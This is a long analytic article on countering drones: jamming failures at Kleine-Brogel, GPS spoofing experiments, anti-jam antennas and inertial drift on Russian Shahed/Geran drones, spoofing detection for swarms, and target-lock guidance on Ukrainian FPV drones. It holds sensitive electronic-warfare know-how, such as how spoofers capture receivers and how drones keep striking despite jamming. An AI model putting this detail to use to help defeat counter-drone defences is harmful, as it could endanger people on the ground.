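INTERPOL describes the results as historical and not necessarily a guide to later performance. It is a partner in Project Courageous, an EU-funded effort that began in 2021 to standardise the testing of counter-drone systems. That project also concentrates on detecting and tracking drones, so an airport could not learn from a standard detection score whether it could bring a drone down.

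### The night of 1–2 November 2025

In 2025, Belgian forces at Kleine-Brogel tried to jam something they had not identified. The air base, in north-east Belgium, reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. The first reports of drones there came on the night of Friday 31 October, according to Belga News Agency's *Drones spotted at Kleine-Brogel military base*.

Three more reports followed on the night of 1–2 November. The defence minister, Theo Francken, wrote on X that Sunday that the drones were a larger type flying at higher altitude, and that a jammer had been used "but without success" (quoted in Silk, 2025, *Belgium*). A helicopter and police vehicles then chased one drone for several kilometres before losing it.

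Francken's post did not give the time of the jamming or describe how the drone moved afterwards, so "without success" could mean several things. If the drone kept circling the base, the jamming had no visible effect. If it flew away, its pilot may have steered it out, its route may have ended, or the jamming may have cut its link and triggered a return to home.

### Why the jammer may have failed

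According to *The country at the heart of NATO couldn't track mystery drones*, Francken speculated that the jammer failed because the drone was too far away or because the jammer was not targeting the right frequency. The Oslo results make distance a plausible reason. A drone 500 metres up and 500 metres away along the ground is about 707 metres from the jammer, which is further than five of the seven successful jammers reached at Oslo. But Francken gave no height, distance or jammer model, so nobody can check this from his account.

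By Monday he was more definite about frequency. Newsday (2025) reports that he told a Belgian broadcaster that small drones had first tested the security services' radio frequencies, and that larger drones had then arrived and changed their own. He said an amateur would not know how to do that.

The argument about amateurs is weak because many ordinary command links hop between channels automatically, and at least one consumer drone switches to 4G when there is interference on its usual link. The story about testing frequencies also has a gap. A drone can be used to find out which bands a jammer covers only while the jammer is transmitting, and Newsday's report mentions no jamming before the larger drones came.

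Two days later Francken told a parliamentary committee that some of the drones seen over Belgium in those weeks used 4G or 5G networks, which made them harder to detect. According to the transcript, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Integraal verslag met vertaald beknopt verslag* (2025), he was describing the sightings in general, not this night. A mobile connection is still a radio link, but a jammer built for the usual drone bands would not block it.

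The aircraft may also have needed no link, though Francken did not establish this. A drone on a stored route could have crossed the base while the jammer blocked every command channel. The other explanations would also explain the failure, so investigators would need other records to tell which is right.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The drone was too far away | A radar or camera track that puts it beyond the distance at which the same jammer stops a similar drone |
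| It used another frequency | A radio recording that shows its command signal outside the jammed band, or leaving that band after jamming began |
| It used a mobile network | Records from nearby masts of a device moving along the drone's path |
| It needed no link | An unchanged flight path while a jammer in range covered every band the drone could receive |
| There was no drone | A helicopter, airliner or bright star in the same direction at the same time |

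A captured drone with its flight log intact would settle most of these questions. Radio silence would be weaker evidence of autonomy, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting.

The radio recordings may not exist. Major General Michel Van Strythem, who led the Belgian military's drone task force, told the same committee that most military sites did not yet have antennas to detect drone signals. The government then bought 84 of them for €10.4 million. The Brussels Times' *Francken under fire as investigation condemns his €50m anti-drone plan* (2026) reports criticism of the purchase, because hostile drones often rely on satellite navigation, mobile networks or a fibre-optic cable instead. These antennas would help to investigate a drone that changed frequency, but may not detect one that flies without a radio link.

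### Whether there was a drone at all

In April 2026 *Pano*, an investigative programme on the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, reported finding no evidence of hostile drones over Belgian bases and airports in late 2025. Federal prosecutors had 29 files open on about 40 incidents and had reached no firm conclusion about their origin, according to sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026). A video that Francken had shared as footage of a large drone over Brussels airport showed a police helicopter.

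That video came from a different place, so it does not disprove the sightings at Kleine-Brogel, but it shows how unreliable identification at night can be, even for officials. Francken himself had acknowledged that after drone reports closed Brussels airport on 4 November, people saw the lights of waiting airliners circling low in the dark and reported them to the police as more drones.

The police chase is better evidence than a call from a resident, since several people apparently followed the same object for some distance. But they lost it, and Francken mentions no photograph, radar track or wreckage in his account.

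The failed jamming is weak evidence that there was no drone. If the object was a star or a helicopter, jamming was certain to fail. If there was a 50% chance of a real drone before the jamming, and the jammer would have stopped a real one 70% of the time, the failure raises the probability that there was no drone from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%. These inputs are invented, and strong evidence from the chase could outweigh this shift. But anyone who cites Kleine-Brogel as proof that autonomous drones defeat jamming has to show that there was a drone, that the jammer could reach it, and that it was flying without a link. The public record does not establish any of these.

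Reports from the Netherlands have the same weakness. Dutch forces fired at suspected drones over Volkel air base on 21 November 2025, and traffic stopped at Eindhoven airport the next day after reports of drones. By January 2026 the military police had found neither drones nor suspects, according to the newspaper *Trouw*, as cited in *Расследование инцидентов с БПЛА в Нидерландах зашло в тупик, пишут СМИ* (2026) by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. *Trouw* had also analysed 60 incidents across Europe, and NL Times reports that in many of them investigators could not confirm that a drone had flown.

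The same NL Times article describes a better-confirmed case near Volkel, where the military police caught a drone operator and seized a small aircraft. Neither report says that anyone used a jammer, so these cases don't show whether jamming works.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank, took a different view in July 2026, blaming a Russian campaign for the 144 incidents it counted in a dozen NATO countries between August 2024 and February 2026, according to BRF's *Bericht* (2026). NL Times' *UK think tank links drone flights above Dutch air bases* (2026) reports that the IISS thought ships in Russia's shadow fleet had likely launched the drones over Volkel and Eindhoven. If the IISS is right, many of the sightings were real. That would make a drone at Kleine-Brogel more likely, but it would not explain why the jammer failed.

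### What else a jammer disrupts

A jammer affects every receiver in range that uses the same frequencies. While planning the exercise, the Oslo organisers identified about 100 risks, including interference with air traffic control and ground radar. They also found that refuelling an airliner requires Wi-Fi on the frequencies they meant to jam. Most suppliers could not select their jammer's frequencies by hand and had to limit the equipment in advance. Norway's communications authority monitored the radio spectrum throughout the exercise.

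The organisers banned all GPS jamming because it could endanger aircraft and many airport systems get their time from GPS. Satellite signals are so weak that jamming can affect a wide area. Even after allowing for the gain from coding, a one-watt jammer would overpower the civilian GPS signal out to roughly nine kilometres in clear air, far beyond most airport fences.

Jamming a drone's mobile connection can also cut off nearby phones, including calls to the emergency services. A defender who widens the jamming to catch drones on unusual frequencies therefore increases the harm to everyone else.

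### Who may jam, and what happens when a drone falls

In the United States, the Communications Act forbids wilful interference with authorised radio communications, so an airport or company cannot legally jam a drone, even over its own land. Congress exempted only a few federal departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, until the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended the exemption to state and local police with the required training.

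Each EU member state decides which countermeasures to use. In an appendix to INTERPOL's report, the EU's aviation safety agency says it expects police to take the lead in most countries. When INTERPOL announced the Oslo exercise in 2021, it noted that many countries had no law allowing authorities to interfere with a drone in flight.

Belgian forces may act against drones above their own bases, and in November 2025 they had orders to try jamming before shooting. The rules were less clear outside the bases, which a drone could leave within seconds. Once a drone leaves, police and prosecutors have to weigh civilian safety laws, according to Brussels Signal (2025), and Francken was still waiting for a legal code that would cover soldiers working in public areas.

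Bringing down a drone outside the base's fence also poses a greater risk to people on the ground. Francken said that a drone shot down near the base, rather than over it, could fall on a house, a car or a person. Jamming doesn't involve bullets, but it can also make a drone fall or land in the wrong place, and the danger grows with the drone's weight. The Mini 2 that suppliers jammed at Oslo weighs 249 grams. The heaviest model in the exercise, DJI's Matrice 210, weighs 3.84 kilograms, so a fall from the same height would release about 15 times as much energy. Police pilots flew the Matrice only in the detection tests.

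## Jamming and faking satellite navigation against drones on programmed routes

A drone on a programmed route carries a list of waypoints, and its autopilot repeatedly compares the drone's estimated position with the next waypoint to work out which way to fly. Jamming the command link doesn't affect this calculation, so the drone flies on unless its failsafe is set to end the mission. Jamming the satellite signals makes the position estimate less accurate over time, while spoofing them lets the defender choose the error.

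If false signals shift a drone's reported position 3 kilometres north of its true one, the autopilot will fly the drone to a point 3 kilometres south of the target, where the reported position matches the target's. The shift can also build up slowly. A false sideways drift of 5 metres per second pushes the drone 300 metres off its route each minute, or 3 kilometres in ten minutes, while its log shows it on course.

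### The White Sands test

In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's command links, which made it fly home on GPS, and had then sent it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) call the claim highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals that are very hard to fake. The three University of Texas at Austin researchers wanted to know how hard it would be to mislead a civilian drone, which uses the open civilian signal.

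They tried it on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's Hornet Mini, a rotorcraft about 1.5 metres long and weighing about 4.5 kilograms. It cost about $80,000, and police forces used the type, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012). Its extended Kalman filter, the same kind of estimator that ArduPilot uses, combined GPS readings with those of an altimeter, a magnetometer, accelerometers and gyroscopes.

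The drone hovered automatically at a height of 15 to 18 metres, depending on the account, and the spoofer was on a hilltop about 620 metres away. The spoofer tracked the real satellites and transmitted copies of their signals that matched the originals at the drone's antenna to within a few metres. When the copies became stronger than the originals, the drone's receiver followed them without a jump in position that might have revealed the switch. The team could then change the position and speed that the receiver reported.

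The fake GPS signals made the receiver report a movement that wasn't happening. The autopilot was holding the drone in one spot, so it flew the opposite way to cancel the movement. In the last three demonstrations the false movement was upwards, so the drone dropped. The Hornet Mini took its height from the altimeter and ignored GPS height, but its filter still used GPS vertical speed to predict the drone's next position, which was enough to bring it down even though the altimeter was working.

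Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) report in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* that their field test caused unrecoverable navigation errors that made the drone crash. According to WNCG, however, a safety pilot took manual control just before the drone hit the ground. In either account, the autopilot did not save the aircraft. The safety pilot could step in because GPS spoofing does not affect the command link. A drone flying a stored route out of its owner's sight has nobody watching who could take over.

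### What limits the method

The sources disagree about how the team had set up the drone. Shepard and colleagues say it was in its stock configuration. Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reports that its "GPS-denied mode", the maker's fallback for flying without satellites, was off for the test. Rees also describes the conditions as ideal and the drone as unprotected. If Rees is right, the test shows that a spoofer can mislead a drone that relies on GPS, but not that spoofing would have worked against the fallback mode.

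Steering a drone by spoofing is much harder than giving it a false position. Once the spoofer has captured the receiver, the drone's control loop no longer measures its true horizontal position. The spoofer's operator has to measure that position from outside, in real time and to within metres, and adjust the false signals to match. The operator also has to predict how the autopilot will react and where it is set to fly. At White Sands, the team knew the drone's intended position because they had commanded it to hover. A defender facing a stranger's drone would have to infer its route from its movements.

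A camera and a laser rangefinder can supply the true position of one drone in clear view, but they help little against fifty drones at night. Shepard and colleagues found that it was not difficult to make a drone spin out of control and crash, but that fine control was difficult. Kerns and colleagues call the control they achieved "rudimentary". *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* describes later experiments on DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber, using a signal generator that an operator could steer live with a joystick. It too lists obstacles to taking over a drone completely through GPS alone without crashing it.

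Building the Texas spoofer also took rare expertise. Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build one from scratch within a year, and that doing so was orders of magnitude harder than building a jammer. A commercial signal simulator could not take over a receiver as smoothly, but they thought it could still confuse a commercial drone. The ratings that Dułowicz and colleagues compiled in 2025 show a similar trade-off. Replaying delayed satellite signals is easy and moderately effective, while forging every satellite channel at once is difficult but works well.

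Cruder methods may be enough for a defender who only wants a drone to miss its target. Diverting a drone does not require metre-level control, but the defender has little control over where it ends up.

### The Shahed and the Geran

The largest test of diversion is in Ukraine, where Russia uses the Shahed-136, an Iranian propeller-driven attack drone with a triangular wing. It flies hundreds of kilometres with a warhead of about 50 kilograms and destroys itself on impact. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian forces recovered the first documented wreck near Kupiansk in September 2022. Russia now builds its own versions under the name Geran.

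The earliest Gerans followed a route loaded before launch and had no radio link to an operator, so command-link jamming had no effect on them. They carried a satellite receiver and an inertial unit that kept them from straying too far when the satellite signal failed. Ukraine therefore concentrated on jamming and spoofing the satellite signals.

One spoofing system, called Lima, gives receivers in Kyiv a false position. During air-raid alerts, residents' map apps sometimes place them in the capital of Peru, according to *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026), a report based on the Spanish news agency EFE. This technique is much cruder than the one at White Sands. Flight software can easily reject a position some 12,000 kilometres away, which leaves the drone without a satellite fix, as jamming would. If the software accepts the position,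 the drone will steer in the wrong direction.

A drone's response to jamming depends on its program. An officer whose unit runs jammers near the Belarusian border told The Kyiv Independent (*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*) that some drones fly on when jammed and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. His unit exploited the second response by switching the jamming on and off, which kept a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. He also said that Russian drones began to fly around his position. Such detours use fuel and shorten a drone's reach. But when Russian engineers change a drone's software or hardware, his unit can overnight lose the ability to bring down that type.

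Since the summer of 2025, many Gerans have also carried radio modems that relay signals between drones. An operator can use this link to steer them in flight, but Ukraine can jam it. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that drones that lose the link do not necessarily crash. According to Dima's report, they keep flying over Kyiv and the surrounding area in search of a signal, which gives air defences more time to shoot them down. By late 2026, Russia had changed the guidance again so that the drones could continue without satellite navigation or the radio link.

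### Antennas that suppress interference by direction

Russia has responded to jamming of satellite navigation mainly with controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs), which have several small antenna elements side by side. A radio wave coming in at an angle reaches some elements slightly earlier than others. Electronics adjust the strength and timing of each element's output before adding them together, so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel out while those from most other directions get through. Engineers call the cancelled direction a null.

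An antenna with N elements can null at most N−1 jammers. Each element has one adjustable weight, and each jammer adds one condition, which requires its weighted signals to add up to zero. With N jammers, the only general solution is to set every weight to zero, which would also block the satellite signals. One weight therefore has to stay fixed, leaving N−1 weights to null up to N−1 jammers.

CSIS traces the number of antenna elements on the Geran, and Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?* (2025) shows a Chinese 12-element antenna from a Shahed recovered in March 2025.

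| When in use | Antenna | Elements | Most sources it can null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Iranian Nasir | 4 | 3 |
| Mid-2023 | Russian Kometa-M4 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2025 | Chinese, in a circle | 8 | 7 |
| March 2025 | Chinese, in two rings | 16 | 15 |
| Mid-2025 | Russian Kometa-M12 | 12 | 11 |
| End of 2025 | Russian Kometa-M16 | 16 | 15 |

The figures in the last column are upper limits. Jamming signals reflected off buildings and hills arrive from other directions and can use up nulls, although two jammers close together may share one. The receiver also loses any satellite in the patch of sky that a null covers. A high-flying drone loses few satellites this way, because jammers on the ground are below it and the satellites are above.

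A null weakens a jammer's signal but does not remove it entirely. In clear air, the one-watt jammer in the earlier airport example would overpower the civilian GPS signal out to about nine kilometres. If a null weakened the jamming by 30 dB, a factor of a thousand, that distance would shrink to a little under 300 metres. A defender can respond with more power or more transmitters in different places. In Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection*, Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force, said that suppressing a Shahed now takes more jamming stations.

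An antenna with more elements cannot necessarily block more jammers. In early 2024 some Russian weapons carried an eight-element Kometa model, apparently made of two four-element modules side by side. If the modules worked separately, each could still null only three sources. CSIS cites an apparent Russian technical report that attributes a rise in Ukraine's interception rate to this design. CSIS puts the rate at 77% in February 2024 and 97% in May. The explanation is uncertain because CSIS could not tell whether the Geran ever carried the antenna, and interceptions include drones brought down by guns and missiles, which work regardless of the antenna.

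### How far a drone drifts without satellites

When jamming succeeds, the drone falls back on its inertial unit. The software adds up the measured accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. Accelerometers and gyroscopes both have small constant errors, called biases, which accumulate in these sums.

After time *t*, an accelerometer bias *a* produces a speed error of *at* and a position error of ½*at*². A bias of one thousandth of gravitational acceleration (0.001 g) produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute.

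A gyroscope bias causes a larger position error over a long flight. If the gyroscope wrongly registers a slow rotation ω, the software's estimate of which way is down tilts by an angle ωt after time t. A small part of gravity is then measured as a sideways acceleration of gωt. Integrating this twice gives a position error of gωt³/6. For a bias of 10 degrees an hour, or about 0.00005 radians a second, the error after one minute is 17 metres.

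| Time without satellites | Distance flown at 50 m/s | Error from 0.001 g accelerometer bias | Error from 10°/hour gyroscope bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 km | 18 m | 17 m |
| 5 minutes | 15 km | 440 m | 2.1 km |
| 10 minutes | 30 km | 1.8 km | 17 km |

The errors are almost equal after one minute, but the gyroscope error grows with the cube of time and is nearly ten times as large as the other after ten minutes.

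These figures assume that nothing corrects the sensors. In long, steady flight, an autopilot can limit the tilt error by using the average accelerometer reading to find which way is down. A magnetometer can limit the heading error. Without one, a gyroscope with the same bias would be 1.7 degrees off after ten minutes, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second would end up about 440 metres to one side of its route. According to Ukrainian military intelligence in Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*, the Geran-4, a jet-powered model from 2026, has gained a magnetometer to reduce gyroscope drift and a camera system that matches the ground against stored images.

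The inertial sensors are also changing. Kyiv Post's *New Russian Shahed Drone Can Target Air and Ground at Once* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Geran with a Japanese inertial module that was introduced in late 2024 for civilian cars.

The drone keeps flying despite this drift. Its autopilot holds it level and steers towards the target's coordinates, using a position estimate that is increasingly wrong. A quadcopter on factory settings may land when it loses its position estimate, because its maker wants to avoid an accident, but the designer of an attack drone has no such reason to make it land.

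The effect of jamming therefore depends heavily on where it starts. A drone that passes through a jammed area can get a new satellite fix on the other side and correct its drift. Jamming around the target prevents that correction. If a drone loses its satellites 10 kilometres before the target and flies at 50 metres per second, it has 200 seconds left to fly, and the two biases above produce errors of about 200 and 630 metres. It would probably miss a bridge but could still hit the city around it.

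Recent attacks on Kyiv fit this calculation. Beskrestnov said that Shaheds were using their last satellite fix before the jamming, together with their own sensors, to head for an area such as the city centre. Oleksandr Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst, told EFE that Russia programs drones to fly on for several kilometres after losing contact. He thinks Russia chose the simplest solution, letting them fly as far as they can and then crash. A few hundred metres of error may not matter to an attacker who accepts a hit anywhere in a city.

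Speed also helps the attacker. CSIS gives the jet-powered Geran-3 a top speed of about 480 kilometres an hour, twice that of the Geran-2. At twice the speed, a drone crosses the same jammed area in half the time, which cuts the position error caused by its accelerometers to a quarter and the error caused by its gyroscopes to an eighth.

### What the Ukrainian counts show

Ukraine's Air Force publishes figures after each night's attack, and for a time it listed drones shot down and drones "lost in location" separately. Many readers took the second number as a count of successful jamming. On 2 October 2024 Russia launched 105 drones. Ukrainian forces shot down 78 and listed 23 (22%) as lost, according to an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported in The Odessa Journal. The lost share rose to 45% over the next two months, according to the same analysis,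 reported in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024).

Drones counted as lost can include some that were not jammed. Ihnat defined a lost drone as one that the Air Force was tracking and that then disappeared from radar. In Euromaidan Press' *Russian Armed Forces increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds*, he said this usually meant that it had run out of fuel or crashed because of electronic warfare. Jamming can make a drone run out of fuel by sending it the wrong way, but a drone can also run out of fuel without being jammed.

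Decoys add to the uncertainty because Russia launches cheap drones alongside the Shaheds to draw fire, and the two look similar on radar. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the remaining 40% decoys. On 19 April 2025 the Air Force listed 36 drones as lost and described all of them as decoys, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

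On the night of 16–17 June 2025, according to Janes (2025), Russia sent 440 drones and decoys, including 280 Shaheds, and Ukraine's Air Force reported 262 targets shot down and 166 lost. The lost aircraft could include as few as six Shaheds, if all 160 of the other aircraft were among them, or as many as 166, if none were. The share of Shaheds lost could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 59%, and jamming need not explain all of those losses.

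By 2026 the Air Force's reports no longer separated drones shot down from drones suppressed. On 24 February it announced that its forces had "shot down or suppressed" 111 of 133 drones, according to ArmyInform's *Air Force* (2026). The General Staff's total for 22–28 November, reported in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, also combines all means, with nearly 1,600 drones stopped out of more than 1,900 launched. The rate was 77% for jet-powered Shaheds and 91% for the rest. Jamming has less time to work on jet-powered drones, but they are also harder to shoot down, and the combined count does not show which of these explains the lower rate.

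According to CSIS, a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. Beskrestnov said that jamming had diverted about 40% of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn 2026. Both men speak for the side that operates the jammers, and Kyiv has some of the densest jamming in the country, so these figures are likely to be above the national average. They still suggest that jamming spoils many attacks, even by drones with 12- or 16-element antennas.

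Dima's report also puts the share of drones stopped by jamming and air defence combined at 87%. Subtracting the 40% from this figure would not give the share shot down, because the 40% covers one city over a few weeks and some of the diverted drones may have been shot down later.

A diverted Shahed keeps flying with its warhead and comes down somewhere that neither side chose, so even an accurate count of diverted drones would not show how many were halted. Kovalenko's warning about drones crashing into squares and housing blocks applies to diverted drones too, which is why he says Ukraine still needs interceptors to destroy them.

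### Detecting false signals

A drone that detects spoofing can stop using the false signals, so better detection makes diversion harder. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues reviewed detection methods and considered none foolproof. A power meter can reveal interference much stronger than the satellite signals, but typically misses false signals that are only slightly stronger. A receiver can look for distortion where real and false signals overlap, though reflections from buildings cause similar distortion. Several antennas can reveal that all the signals come from the same direction, but this requires extra hardware.

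Satellite operators could also add a digital signature that a spoofer cannot forge. Under the proposals of that time, a receiver could have checked each satellite only once every five minutes, during which a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 15 kilometres.

Humphreys told Congress that July that civilian drones above 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms) should have to carry spoof-resistant navigation for non-recreational flights in national airspace (Humphreys 2012, in *Taking It to the House*). The rule would not have covered the Hornet Mini, the drone his team had just spoofed, because it weighed about 10 pounds.

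Checking the satellite position against the inertial sensors needs no new hardware, but drift limits the check. An accelerometer bias of 0.001 g could easily make the two disagree by 100 metres after five minutes. The software has to tolerate differences of that size or it will keep rejecting good satellite fixes, and a spoofer can stay within the tolerance by shifting the false position gradually. Kerns and colleagues analysed covert spoofing of this kind, in which the drone may end up far from its flight plan without triggering an alarm. In 2026, Sharifi and colleagues still listed a combined satellite and inertial check suitable for low-cost autopilots among the needs for future research.

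Drones flying in a group may also be able to detect spoofing by comparing their computed positions with the known distances between them. When one transmitter spoofs a whole swarm, every drone computes nearly the same position, which contradicts those distances. A more elaborate attack called GNSS-WASP avoids the contradiction by using transmitters a few kilometres away, one for each satellite, to shift the whole formation while almost preserving its shape.

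Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, look for signs that the transmitters are close, which this attack cannot hide. Radio waves spread out in spheres. After travelling 20,000 kilometres from a satellite, a wave is practically flat across a swarm 90 metres wide. A wave from 5 kilometres away is still noticeably curved, so it reaches the drones at the edge later than a flat wave would. For a drone at distance q from the swarm's centre, measured perpendicular to the line of sight, and a transmitter at distance d, the extra path is q²/(2d). If q is 45 metres and d is 5 kilometres, the extra path is 20 centimetres, compared with less than a millimetre for a real satellite. The attacker cannot remove this curvature by delaying a transmitter's signal, because the delay is the same for every drone.

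Twenty centimetres is small compared with the errors of an ordinary receiver, so the test pools measurements from all the drones over ten seconds. In simulations with 16 drones in straight flight, it detected the attack in 13% to 60% of these windows, compared with at most 5% for the countermeasure that came with GNSS-WASP. When the swarm turned in formation and its receivers measured frequency shifts precisely, the new test detected the attack in every window.

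If the windows were independent, the test would miss the attack in six windows in a row, a minute of flight, 43% of the time at a detection rate of 13% per window and 0.4% of the time at 60%. Real windows are not fully independent, because the satellites and transmitters hardly move between them. Park and Yoo flew no aircraft and transmitted no signals, so nobody yet knows how well the test works with reflections and real receiver noise. An attacker can evade the test by moving the transmitters further away, although the distance needed grows with the square of the swarm's width.

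Once a drone's software rejects false signals, the drone has no satellite position and starts to drift, like a jammed drone. Park and Yoo point out that correcting a position shift shared by the whole swarm requires some of the drones to have an independent position reference. Shepard and colleagues likewise recommended pairing spoofing detection with a way to fly without GPS.

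## Attack drones in Ukraine that finish the strike after losing the pilot's signal

A jammed Geran goes off course because its autopilot steers towards coordinates using an increasingly inaccurate estimate of its own position. A drone that steers towards an object in its camera's view doesn't need coordinates for that part of the flight, so losing satellite navigation matters little once the target is in sight. The pilot's radio link is then the main thing left to jam.

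The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a quadcopter, which a pilot flies into the target using live video from its front camera. If a jammer blocks the video or the commands over the last few hundred metres, the pilot can no longer aim. Software called target lock takes over the aiming.

### From the pilot's mark to the target

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers to describe several target-lock systems. Drone makers told CSIS that one called VGI-9 was among the most widely used. The pilot flies to the target area by hand and looks for the target in an enlarged part of the video. Once the pilot finds it and switches on the lock, the onboard computer flies the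 rest of the way.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS a similar module. The pilot flips a switch, and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then follows the target while another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps refining the target's outline as it moves.

To follow an object, the software stores its appearance and finds the closest match in each new camera frame. This works even if the target is moving, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* (2025). The guidance software then steers by the object's position in the frame. If the object drifts left, the drone turns left, and if it drifts down, the drone descends more steeply. By repeating these corrections many times a second, the drone closes in on the object without working out either one's location on a map.

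The tracking loop, like the loop that keeps a drone level, runs over wiring inside the airframe and has no radio receiver to jam. When the radio link fails, the pilot can no longer see the video or send commands, but the onboard computer still receives every frame and keeps steering the drone towards the object it is tracking. A VGI-9 pilot can make small corrections, for example towards the thinner armour on a tank, only while the link works.

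The software can also adjust the pilot's choice of target. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report (Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his system has a memory bank of objects such as cars and motorcycles. He says that if he sets a mark 2 to 3 kilometres from a car during the approach, the system adjusts to the car. This helps a pilot who has only a blurred picture, but it means the software partly determines what the drone hits.

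### Twelve seconds without a pilot

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that, according to CSIS, cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 12 seconds to cross the last 300 metres.

With target lock, the drone keeps correcting its course during those 12 seconds. Without it, the drone either falls or holds its last course, depending on how its owner set it up. If its motors stop at a height of 50 metres, it hits the ground after about 3 seconds, some 220 metres short of the target (ignoring air resistance). If it holds a course that is 3 degrees off, it misses by about 16 metres. A truck driving across its path at 10 metres per second will have moved 120 metres in the 12 seconds since the pilot last saw it.

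The pilot has to set the lock before jamming cuts the link. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A drone that locks on at 1 kilometre flies for 28 seconds before it enters a 300-metre jammed zone, which leaves plenty of margin. But if the jammer cuts the link before the drone is close enough to lock on, the pilot cannot mark a target.

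In clear air, the radius of the jammed zone also grows almost in proportion to the pilot's distance. A jammer that breaks the link at 300 metres when the pilot is 5 kilometres away would break it at about 1.2 kilometres when the pilot is 20 kilometres away. That is beyond the average lock range, although a relay drone closer to the target would shrink the zone. Mex hit what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away, and he told Reuters that the strike would have been impossible without the guidance system.

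For jamming earlier in the flight, VGI-9 has a simpler cruise control function that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. The pilot switches it on when the signal-quality reading on the screen drops. The drone can then cross the jammed area, and the pilot may regain control on the other side. This helps little if the jammer is next to the target, because the link may not return before the drone arrives.

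### The hit rates in the CSIS study

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of FPV strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attacker needs an average of about seven drones per hit at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. This roughly matches CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now do what previously took eight or nine.

The figures come from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who CSIS says agreed on them. CSIS gives no count of flights, and some of the companies sell the software. The study's author, Kateryna Bondar, is a former adviser to Kyiv, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. In a July 2024 Reuters interview carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official had already predicted a hit rate of about 80% for such drones, so the later figure may partly reflect that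 earlier expectation. Units may also have saved the new modules for their best crews or easiest targets.

Operators expect the drone to strike within what they call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily the spot that would destroy it. The maker of another system, ZIR, claims a precision of about 90 centimetres. Fog, rain, snow and darkness can hide a target from the camera.

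The increase doesn't measure the effect of jamming alone, because target lock also helps with other problems that make ordinary FPV missions fail. Hills block the radio signal, targets move, and video reaches the pilot late. CSIS puts the video delay at two to three seconds, in which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 to 75 metres.

As a rough check, skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so it raises their success rate by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.7 instead of three or four. If they face the same jamming as other pilots, much of the difference between 15% and 75% must come from flying skill. If the success rate is 40% for skilled pilots without the software and 75% with target lock, the software saves at most about 47% of the strikes that could have succeeded. Jamming accounts for only part of that share, since the software also compensates for hills,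 delays and the errors that even good pilots make.

### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled FPV drones to the edges of Russian air bases and attacked the bombers parked there. Its head, Vasyl Maliuk, said there were 150 drones, according to the SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. The SBU claimed hits on 41 aircraft at four airfields.

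The Security Service of Ukraine said in its 4 June statement, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI". The warhead then went off automatically on contact with the target. The statement describes something closer to a stored mission, although many later reports cite it as an early case of target lock. An ordinary autopilot can follow a stored route, and a warhead that explodes on contact doesn't need to recognise anything.

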